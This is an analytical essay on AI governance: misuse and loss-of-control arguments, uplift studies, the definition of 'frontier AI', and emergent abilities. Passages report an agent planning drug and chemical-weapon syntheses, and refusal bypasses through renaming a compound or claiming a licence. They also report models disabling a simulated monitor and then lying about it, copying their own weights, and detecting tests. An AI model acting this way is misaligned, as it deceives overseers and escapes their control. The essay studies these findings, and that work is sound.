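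In the hardest test, the three researchers gave the agent a tray of chemicals and a robot that measures and mixes liquids, and asked it to carry out two standard reactions. The agent looked up the reactions online, chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. When it got the name of the heating device wrong, it checked the manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis detected the intended products of both reactions.

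Boiko and colleagues also asked the agent to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons. For four of the 11 prompts (36%), the agent produced a plan and tried to look up how to carry it out. It refused the other seven, two because it recognised the names heroin and mustard gas, and five after searching the web. The researchers thought a user could get around such refusals by renaming a drug "Compound A" or falsely claiming to have a licence.

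This is better evidence for the 2023 argument, because GPT-4 was a commercial product for general use and could find information, plan a procedure and operate equipment. But the dangerous part of the experiment ended with written plans, which nobody carried out. Anderljung and colleagues go further than the results when they describe an agent that had remote control of an automated "cloud" laboratory and was sometimes willing to "outline and execute on viable methods" for making drugs and chemical weapons. The agent ran only harmless reactions, using the liquid-handling robot. Its work with the cloud laboratory, a facility that customers operate over the internet, mostly showed that it could find the right commands in the documentation.

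Neither experiment had a comparison group, and the agent took much of its chemistry from web pages that a person could also have read. To find out whether AI adds to the danger, researchers need to measure "uplift", or how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. The two experiments were a good reason to start measuring uplift, but did not show that the models of 2023 made an attack more likely.

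### Misuse before 2023

Concern about the misuse of AI was also several years old. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended three months after ChatGPT appeared. They noted that earlier work on the social effects of AI had paid more attention to unintended harms such as biased algorithms. They left out accidents and races between developers, which they considered important but outside their subject.

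*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by 26 authors, expected AI to make attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. One of its main examples was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim. These messages work better than mass emails but take skilled labour, which AI could supply. The report also described a scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb and recognises a minister's face. It predicted that AI would give unskilled people "previously high-skill attack capabilities", and its example was a self-aiming sniper rifle. The 2023 argument about bioweapons is nearly the same, but the report's three areas were digital, physical and political security, and did not include biological weapons.

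Several of these authors took part in the 2023 work. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Ho paper and the Anderljung paper, Allan Dafoe co-wrote the Ho paper, and Shahar Avin co-wrote the Anderljung paper. Surprisingly, the global watchdog that Roman Yampolskiy designed with Ramamoorthy was for AGI, even though he co-wrote the malicious-use report in the same year.

One likely reason is that governments could deal with the different programs of 2018 under separate laws, one for drones and another for fraudulent email. By 2023 the same model could write fraudulent email, debug malicious code and answer questions about chemistry, so rules for its developer could address all of these uses.

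The 2023 proposals were new in making the misuse of general-purpose models a leading reason for an international AI body. Earlier writing on AI governance had already discussed misuse, and treaties against chemical and biological weapons had long tried to prevent the misuse of other technologies.

### Extinction stayed on the agenda

The older fear of AGI was still prominent in 2023. OpenAI's post in May was about superintelligence. Hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. *International Agreements on AI Safety* covers several proposals from that year concerned mainly with extinction or AGI, including Andrea Miotti's plans for a global limit on training.

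The 2023 authors discussed misuse without abandoning the concern about loss of control. Anderljung and colleagues list both, and call it "rash" to dismiss the possibility that future systems will deceive their users. Ho and colleagues give loss of control less space, but the safety research they want to fund includes work on misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions. They set aside for later the danger of an arms race between states, which had been central to Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's design.

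Some critics thought both concerns were distractions. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, the AI researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They were right that these harms already had victims in 2023, whereas the evidence on chemical weapons consisted of predictions and plans. But they also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and denied that the models could reason. A language model corrected a faulty laboratory program, which a Magic 8 Ball could not do, and later models are far more capable.

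### How the change affects an institution

A concern with misuse makes international rules more urgent, because people are exposed to the misuse of models already on the market until rules are in place. If the danger is AGI, governments can agree on principles and wait, as Chesterman suggested in 2021 when he proposed periodic reviews of progress.

The risk of misuse also gives more states a reason to take part. Only a few countries could compete to build AGI, but a criminal in almost any country can use a model to harm people almost anywhere. Ho and colleagues argue that national rules cannot fully protect even a government's own territory, because foreign models and their effects cross its borders. Rival powers may find it easier to agree on keeping weapons from terrorists than on which of them should lead in AI. But this common interest has limits, since governments also use cyberattacks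 and may want AI to improve them.

Wider interest has not yet led to wide membership in international AI initiatives. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important ones, while about a hundred had joined none.

The largest change is that an institution must address what happens after a model's release. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's watchdog would have concentrated on who was building AGI. To prevent misuse, someone must also control who can use a finished model, watch for suspicious requests, and keep thieves from copying the weights. A company can do much of this while the model runs on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model on computers the company can't monitor.

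Securing a model's weights only delays the spread of its capabilities. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that only a few companies can afford today would cost a hundredth as much in four years. They therefore suggest that states might later need to control inputs such as chips, although such controls would also obstruct harmless uses.

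Developers have begun to restrict access voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or supply critical software. It planned to make models this capable generally available once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Specialised biological tools are much less protected. One survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 such tools.

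### Evidence on biological weapons

Since 2023 researchers have measured uplift directly, with mixed results. Early studies found little or none, but they were small, and better models soon made them outdated. In a more recent trial that used harmless tasks in place of the steps of acquiring a bioweapon, people with an unrestricted model did substantially better than people with only the internet. Another study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments.

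The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) went further and had beginners grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus in a laboratory. Of the 77 people with access to language models, 4 completed all three steps, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the language-model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, but no other step showed a significant difference.

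This result is somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models. But so few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. The result does suggest that it is much easier for a model to answer a virologist's questions than to turn a beginner into a virologist.

Developers have become more worried since then. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models, in some cases because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical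 training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but it was not certain. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, not counts of successful attacks, but they concern much stronger models than those in the laboratory trial.

### Evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, because real attackers are using AI. According to the 2026 report, AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. In a competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can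 use the same ability to repair their software first, so it is unclear which side gains more. The report also warns that attacks may appear more common partly because companies have become better at detecting them.

Loss of control is harder to judge. The 2026 report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for it, but described early signs of them. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another test, a model copied weights to a new server after being told they were its own. The length of the tasks that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

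Developers were fairly calm in their own assessments in 2026. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier model. For Fable 5.1, the company raised its rating of the risk of such behaviour from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. But models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

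### Which concern leads now

Misuse comes first in the texts that governments support. The Bletchley Declaration named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. The 2026 report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has four sections on malicious use and one on loss of control. It omits bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, and leaves such broader concerns largely to other bodies, including a UN scientific panel. Those subjects are closer to earlier international work on AI ethics, such as the OECD's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation.

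The most ambitious treaty proposals still begin with loss of control. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* opens with the possible extinction of humanity. Chesterman, writing in 2026, also considers the lack of a red line against uncontrollable AI the main gap in global governance. But he sees signs that fears about cybersecurity after the release of Claude Mythos Preview were beginning to change governments' attitudes. He thinks that major new international institutions usually come out of a crisis, as the United Nations did after the Second World War, and that cyberattacks are already giving governments something concrete to respond to.

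## Frontier AI as a category to regulate

Anyone writing rules for dangerous general-purpose models has to decide which models to cover. Covering every model would burden thousands of harmless products, but waiting for proof of danger would mean acting too late. The 2023 proposals addressed this problem with a category called "frontier AI". In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe ...". This seems to have been the first careful definition of the category.

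### The parts of the definition

A frontier model must be a foundation model, which rules out systems with a single use. Anderljung and colleagues suggest identifying foundation models by how broad their training data is. A huge collection of web pages touches on many economically or strategically useful tasks, whereas weather records do not. They concede that breadth is hard to define, and that a regulator might do better to list qualifying behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics.

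The paper sets no numerical threshold for "highly capable." It proposes looking for models that advance the state of the art, and treating a very large amount of training compute as an early sign of such a model.

The definition set a high bar by limiting severe risks to significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through either misuse or accident. The authors wanted to regulate a model's development only if the model could do so much harm that remedies afterwards would not be enough. They left the exact bar open. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but the list might grow over the years until it overburdened developers. Officials could instead estimate the scale and probability of the harm, though the authors expected such estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious.

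"Frontier AI Regulation", published in July 2023, defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The most important word in this definition is "could". The paper did not identify any existing model as having such capabilities, so a category limited to models that do have them would have been empty. "Could" also makes the rules apply before anyone knows what a model can do. This matters because the proposed duties, such as risk assessments and outside testing, are how a developer finds out whether a model is dangerous. If those duties applied only to models known to be dangerous, a developer could avoid them by not checking.

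Regulators of other technologies already treated newness as a reason for oversight. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which forbids companies to make any "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and anything not on it counts as new, even if nobody suspects it is harmful. Among proposals for international AI bodies, Wilson's "reasonable grounds for concern" came closest to this approach, but it required experts to review each technology before any duty applied, whereas a large new model falls into the frontier category simply because nobody yet knows its limits.

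The drawback is that almost any large model "could" be dangerous, and the definition does not specify how likely the danger has to be. An appendix narrows it a little by requiring "good reason to believe" that a model might qualify. Anderljung and colleagues admit that someone must still judge the likelihood of danger before deciding whether the rules apply. Some of the 24 authors therefore preferred to cover any development that aims at novel and broad capabilities, for example by using more training compute than any system already in use. This version is easier to apply, but it does not mention danger.

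### How the phrase came to mean danger

"Frontier" has long been a term of praise in technology. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the adjective as "at the forefront or cutting edge", and its first example, from 1955, concerns guided missiles. *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the history of the phrase, reports that a search of newspapers and academic journals found it appearing around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, planned to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest journal articles in the search, from 2019, were also by Chinese researchers and covered medicine and finance. The medical article discussed ethical problems, but none of these writers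 used the phrase for a class of dangerous models.

That changed within a few months in 2023. In April the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it explained the new name with a definition that closely follows a July blog post by Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager. Both describe models whose capabilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". The Frontier Model Forum, which four leading developers founded in late July, instead used "frontier" for large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.

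For the Bletchley summit, the British government chose a definition much closer to the companies'. Its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit*, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit was held because such models might be dangerous, but danger was no longer part of the definition. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI* (2023), named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. So that autumn the government used the phrase both for models that might be dangerous and for the best models available.

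The Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations*, for example, combined the two definitions, describing frontier models as those that match or exceed today's best and could pose severe risks. This version covers the fewest models because a model must meet both conditions. The Bletchley summit did not settle the definition. The UK government claimed only that the summit's declaration had established "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".

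### Neighbouring terms

Writers often use "frontier AI" interchangeably with several other terms. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems. The differences matter in law partly because courts in many countries give a word its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists meant. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is a convenient example for comparing the most common terms.

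| Term | What a system needs to qualify | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-4 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Broad training data and many possible uses | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose AI | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI | High capability and generality, as Ho and colleagues use it | Yes | Depends on what counts as "high" |
| Frontier AI, summit definition | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the best current models | Yes | No |
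| Frontier AI, Anderljung definition | Possible capabilities that pose severe risks | Arguable; the authors expected the next generation to qualify | Less likely, after years of use |
| AGI | Ability that matches or exceeds people's across most cognitive tasks | No | No |

Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because European legislators were already using it for a wider class. The nearest European equivalent to frontier AI is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a smaller group within that class with extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used "dual-use foundation model" for a similar idea.

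The difference between frontier AI and AGI matters most for an international body. Nobody had built AGI in 2023, but some model is always the most advanced, so an agency for frontier AI could start work before its members agreed on what intelligence is or how soon machines might surpass people.

### Most advanced and most dangerous

Being among the most advanced models at a given time and being dangerous are separate criteria, and several kinds of system meet only one of them. The two were easy to conflate in 2023 because the newest and largest models were the most likely to have dangerous new abilities.

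Anderljung and colleagues exclude a model that can only design pathogens, however dangerous it may be, because it is not a foundation model. They reason that people who build such a tool intend the harm or can foresee it, so existing laws should already apply, and legislators should urgently fill any gaps. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune for the same purpose would still count. Their reasoning works less well for tools built for good purposes, such as the drug-design program MegaSyn, which its own developers easily adapted to design poisons. The British summit's scope included some narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, but the UK government's discussion paper left out powerful narrow systems.

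The opposite problem is that a model can stop counting as frontier AI without becoming less capable. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who discuss AI risk with policymakers, points out that GPT-4 would stop being a frontier model once a much more powerful GPT-5 appeared. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out. Under the Anderljung definition, such a model would leave the category only if people learned that the risk was smaller than they had feared, or if society's defences improved.

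An open-weight model that is some months behind the leaders is in a similar position, and nobody can withdraw it. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) predicted that open-source models would almost certainly keep improving behind the frontier. Such models would never meet the "most advanced" test, but they may acquire a dangerous ability soon after the leading models do, and then far more people can use it without a company watching. The trailing model might therefore do more damage than the leader. Anderljung and colleagues saw part of this problem and suggested some minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models well below any compute threshold, since other people could train them further.

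Developers can also make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used answers from an OpenAI model to train Alpaca, an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. They soon took it offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the instructions for making it stayed online. A small distilled model would rarely match the best, so it would usually fail the "most advanced" test. Whether it is dangerous depends on which abilities it picks up from the larger model, and only testing can establish that. Rules based on size or cost are likely to miss such models. Biden's order, for example, covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters.

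The hardest case is an agent built from ordinary models. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. They cite research in which a model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other simple tools did much better than the same model without them. But their definition applies to models, and adding a tool does not create a new model. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes products such as OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw, which connect a model to software that lets it operate a computer. The model inside is not always a frontier model, and Sexton warns that rules for models will not cover these systems.

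Both tests are useful. The "most advanced" test shows where surprises are likely, so it is a reasonable way to choose which new models to examine. It is a poor way to decide which models need safeguards, because a model that needs them still does after a stronger one appears. One way to combine the tests is to define "frontier" as "not yet understood". In the Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, a compute threshold marks the "unknown frontier", and governments would raise it once they considered the models above it safe. Models would then leave the category because people had studied them, not merely because stronger ones had appeared.

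### Objections to the term

Many critics objected to the origins of the term "frontier AI" before they objected to its content. In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the Bletchley summit, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI, asked for evidence, because the first proper definition he could find came from a paper written mostly by people outside OpenAI. The exchange prompted Making Science Public's search, which found the phrase in print at least five years earlier.

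Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the phrase but had a point about influence. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and others worked for Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI published the paper on its website, and the companies named their forum after frontier models less than three weeks later. The definition places new duties on these same companies, which is some evidence of good faith, but expensive duties can keep out competitors. Anderljung and colleagues themselves list concentration of power in licensed companies and rules biased towards industry among the dangers of their proposal. The companies also gave up little at first. *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, contrasts the rhetoric about a historic moment with its results, which were mostly voluntary commitments and non-binding codes.

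Other critics object to the word "frontier" itself. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) called for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'". In Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued that the idea of land free for the taking had served in American history as "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". They accused technology companies of using the same image to avoid answering to anyone. They acknowledged that the race to build AI products is "not the same as the California gold rush", but thought that the prospect of huge profits could distort people's values in a similar way.

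This describes how companies advertise AI better than it describes the regulatory term. Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier" to argue for more oversight, and the Chinese officials and researchers who wrote about frontier AI in 2018 and 2019 were presumably not thinking of the American West. The associations still affect how people hear the word. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* mentions one person who connected it with colonialism, but also notes that it is usually well received in Washington, where politicians remember Kennedy's "New Frontier". A less loaded phrase, such as "highly capable foundation model", would serve most of the same purposes.

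A more serious objection is that talk of frontier AI draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Hanna and Bender argued this in Scientific American, and Stilgoe called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary". He and others held a separate event that week on subjects such as policing, workers' rights and AI's effects on the climate. In reply, the Centre for Future Generations argued that governments can address the special problems of frontier AI without neglecting those of older systems. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends thinking ahead about frontier systems as long as the speculation stays within what people can reasonably understand from present knowledge.

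The Bletchley summit had limited time and spent most of it on frontier AI. Legislation can cover more, as the EU's AI Act does: it bans some harmful uses of AI, regulates other high-risk uses, and sets separate duties for the most capable models. The objection was therefore a fair criticism of the summit's agenda, but it is a weaker argument against having a frontier category.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their 2023 definition lacked the precision regulators would need, and they found none of the ways they described to sharpen it fully satisfying. Legislators often start with a general definition and let an agency supply the details, but this has become riskier in the United States. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the problem with a dispute over the words "small electric motor". The Department of Energy decided that these included motors of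 up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won in 2011 because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024. An agency's definition of "frontier" could also be challenged in court, so Congress would need to state clearly who may define the term.

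### Definitions by capability, and where the category stands in 2026

The most direct remedy is to define the category by what a model can do, as the EU's law does in part. Under that law, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. A model trained with a large amount of compute is presumed to have them. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute but is equally capable.

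California tried another method in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. An early version covered models trained above a compute threshold, and any later model expected to perform about as well as one trained at that scale in 2024. Someone who found a cheaper way to build an equally powerful model would still have had to obey the law. Because the standard was fixed, a model would have stayed covered after better ones overtook it, but in time the bill would have covered a great many ordinary models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the capability test with a minimum training cost. The governor vetoed the final version.

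Before a training run, developers can estimate how much compute it will use, but they generally cannot measure what a model can do until they have trained it. Regulators can therefore use a definition based on capability to decide which models need approval for release, but it is much less useful for deciding which training runs need precautions. Those precautions matter because a thief could steal a dangerous model before its release.

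American legislators have mostly separated the two ideas that Anderljung and colleagues combined. California's later law, SB 53, defines a frontier model by its training compute alone and uses a separate term, "catastrophic risk", for the danger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a broad federal draft from 2026 largely follows the definitions in California and other states.

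A narrower bill before the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same structure. Its definition of catastrophic risk is far more exact than anything in the 2023 paper. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon with information that is not public, or escaping its developer's control. The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That suits a category of the most advanced models, which use more and more compute, but if developers learned to build dangerous models with less, officials could not extend the rules to them. The House referred the bill to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

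Experts still disagree about which companies are at the frontier. In May 2026 Sexton listed seven frontier models, including one from the French company Mistral. Three months later Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, classed France as a country without a frontier developer, because the estimated compute for Mistral's models is below California's threshold. Sexton meant the most advanced models at the time, whereas Schwab and colleagues applied a legal definition. Sexton expects the case for flexible, capability-based definitions to strengthen as more models cross the thresholds.

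The White House has moved towards testing capabilities, but out of public view. An executive order in June 2026 provided for classified benchmarks for advanced models (Mullick, 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*) and created a voluntary framework for frontier models. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as one of the open questions. Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to do well on the tests, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the government has chosen the right models.

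The broadest recent definition comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. For its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a group that included experts from Chinese technology companies and the British Standards Institution. Ó hÉigeartaigh had questioned Stilgoe's account of the term three years earlier. The report defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for compute or parameters. Its definition includes leading models in specialised fields, which could bring in the pathogen designer that the 2023 definition left out. It also covers agents, groups of agents that work together, and robots, provided that they run on frontier models. An agent built from ordinary models therefore seems to fall outside, although the report says that the boundary shifts with a system's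 tools and permissions. Qiao and colleagues could leave the boundary flexible because nobody has to obey their definition, but a company facing fines would want to know exactly where it was.

Few governments outside the main AI powers have made frontier AI a category in binding law. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Three-quarters of the binding instruments they found do not define general-purpose AI, let alone its most advanced systems. Definitions appear mainly in strategies and guidance, where imprecision has few consequences. Most binding duties fall on those who use or sell AI systems, and of the 20, only the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated.

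## Unpredictable capabilities as an argument for testing

The 2023 definition of frontier AI covers models that "could" be dangerous because its authors thought nobody could reliably tell in advance which models would be. Anderljung and colleagues called this the "unexpected capabilities problem". It was one of their three reasons for regulating frontier models differently from other software, along with the difficulty of preventing misuse after release and the speed at which models spread. Their argument runs as follows:

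1. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters.
2. Particular abilities can nevertheless appear suddenly.
3. Some of these abilities could be dangerous.
4. Neither the developer nor the state can foresee which abilities a new model will have.
5. Developers must therefore have models tested before releasing them.

The claim that new capabilities appear suddenly is easy to confuse with the claim that they are hard to predict. Critics have mostly attacked the first, but the argument for testing depends much more on the second.

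### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

In training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its "loss" measures how bad these predictions are on average. Loss falls along a regular curve as models grow, and researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law. The most widely used version, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, is

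loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that remains however much N and D increase. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents from small models, and can then calculate the expected loss of a much larger model before training it.

But the loss is an average over many kinds of text, and doesn't show whether the model can add, write a program or plan a cyberattack. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Anthropic researchers published the paper nine months before the release of ChatGPT. It collected published results in which a model's score on one task had jumped while its loss fell smoothly.

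A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They plotted scores against training compute for eight tasks and five families of models. In each test, the model saw a few solved examples and then a new problem. Scores stayed close to those of random guessing until models reached a certain size, and then rose well above that level. The table gives examples from both papers.

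| Task | Models | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25% | Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion parameters | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs that solve a given problem | Google models | 6% at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |
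| Judging a word's meaning in context | GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM | No better than guessing at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Above guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last example is the best evidence about how well developers can predict capabilities, because even GPT-3's developers misjudged what would fix its failure on the word-meaning test. They suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general architecture but far more compute.

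The same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, while Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much. Wei and colleagues expected that better data could make an ability appear with less compute.

Ganguli and colleagues also worried that a model might have an ability nobody had noticed. A company had adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. To show that a harmful ability can develop without anyone intending it, the researchers also asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they strongly opposed.

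This part of the 2023 case for regulation did rest on new evidence from large language models. Chesterman's design for an international agency, the last major one before ChatGPT, came out a year before these two papers. Writers on AI governance used the evidence sooner. Ganguli and colleagues included policy recommendations in their paper. One of the colleagues, Jack Clark, had written with Jess Whittlestone in 2021 that governments should measure AI systems themselves, and Whittlestone later co-wrote the Anderljung paper.

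### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

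| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy on each token rises by less than a quarter between the first row and the last, but accuracy on the whole answer rises more than eightfold. Weaker models look even worse than they are, because a model that gets half its tokens right will answer about one question in a thousand correctly and will probably score zero on a test of 100. A graph of the scores shows a flat line followed by a steep climb, even if the model's underlying skill has improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the simple formula reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

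"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It used GPT-3 models of different sizes, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens had to be changed, added or removed to correct each answer, performance improved gradually. Testing with more questions also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

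The three also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, they counted an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff.

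Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only that some of the claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, and they expressly declined to say that language models cannot have such abilities. Some people still treated the matter as settled. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about emergent abilities. The science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that rigorous statistics had "debunked" the earlier paper, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

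Wei and colleagues had also considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still close to guessing. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because abilities also emerged on many tasks that only require a model to choose the right category. They also couldn't predict from the improving loss at what model size the scores would rise.

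### Replies to the objection

Anderljung and colleagues responded in an appendix with two points. First, all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about. Passengers in a self-driving car want to know how often it crashes, and a car that almost avoids a crash has still crashed. Second, nobody knows in advance which gradual measure to use. Suppose a model has to multiply 12 by 3. An answer of 35 is numerically close to the correct 36, but an answer of 15 may mean that the model's only mistake was adding instead of multiplying. A researcher could reasonably call either answer "less wrong", and the two choices could lead to different forecasts.

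In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei added that some jumps in ability still appear when a different measure is used. When models converted text from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss changed direction abruptly at a certain model size. Wei agreed that a gradual measure would be very valuable if it could predict the scores people care about, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. GPT-4's loss on some tests was predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviour was hard to predict even from models with half its compute.

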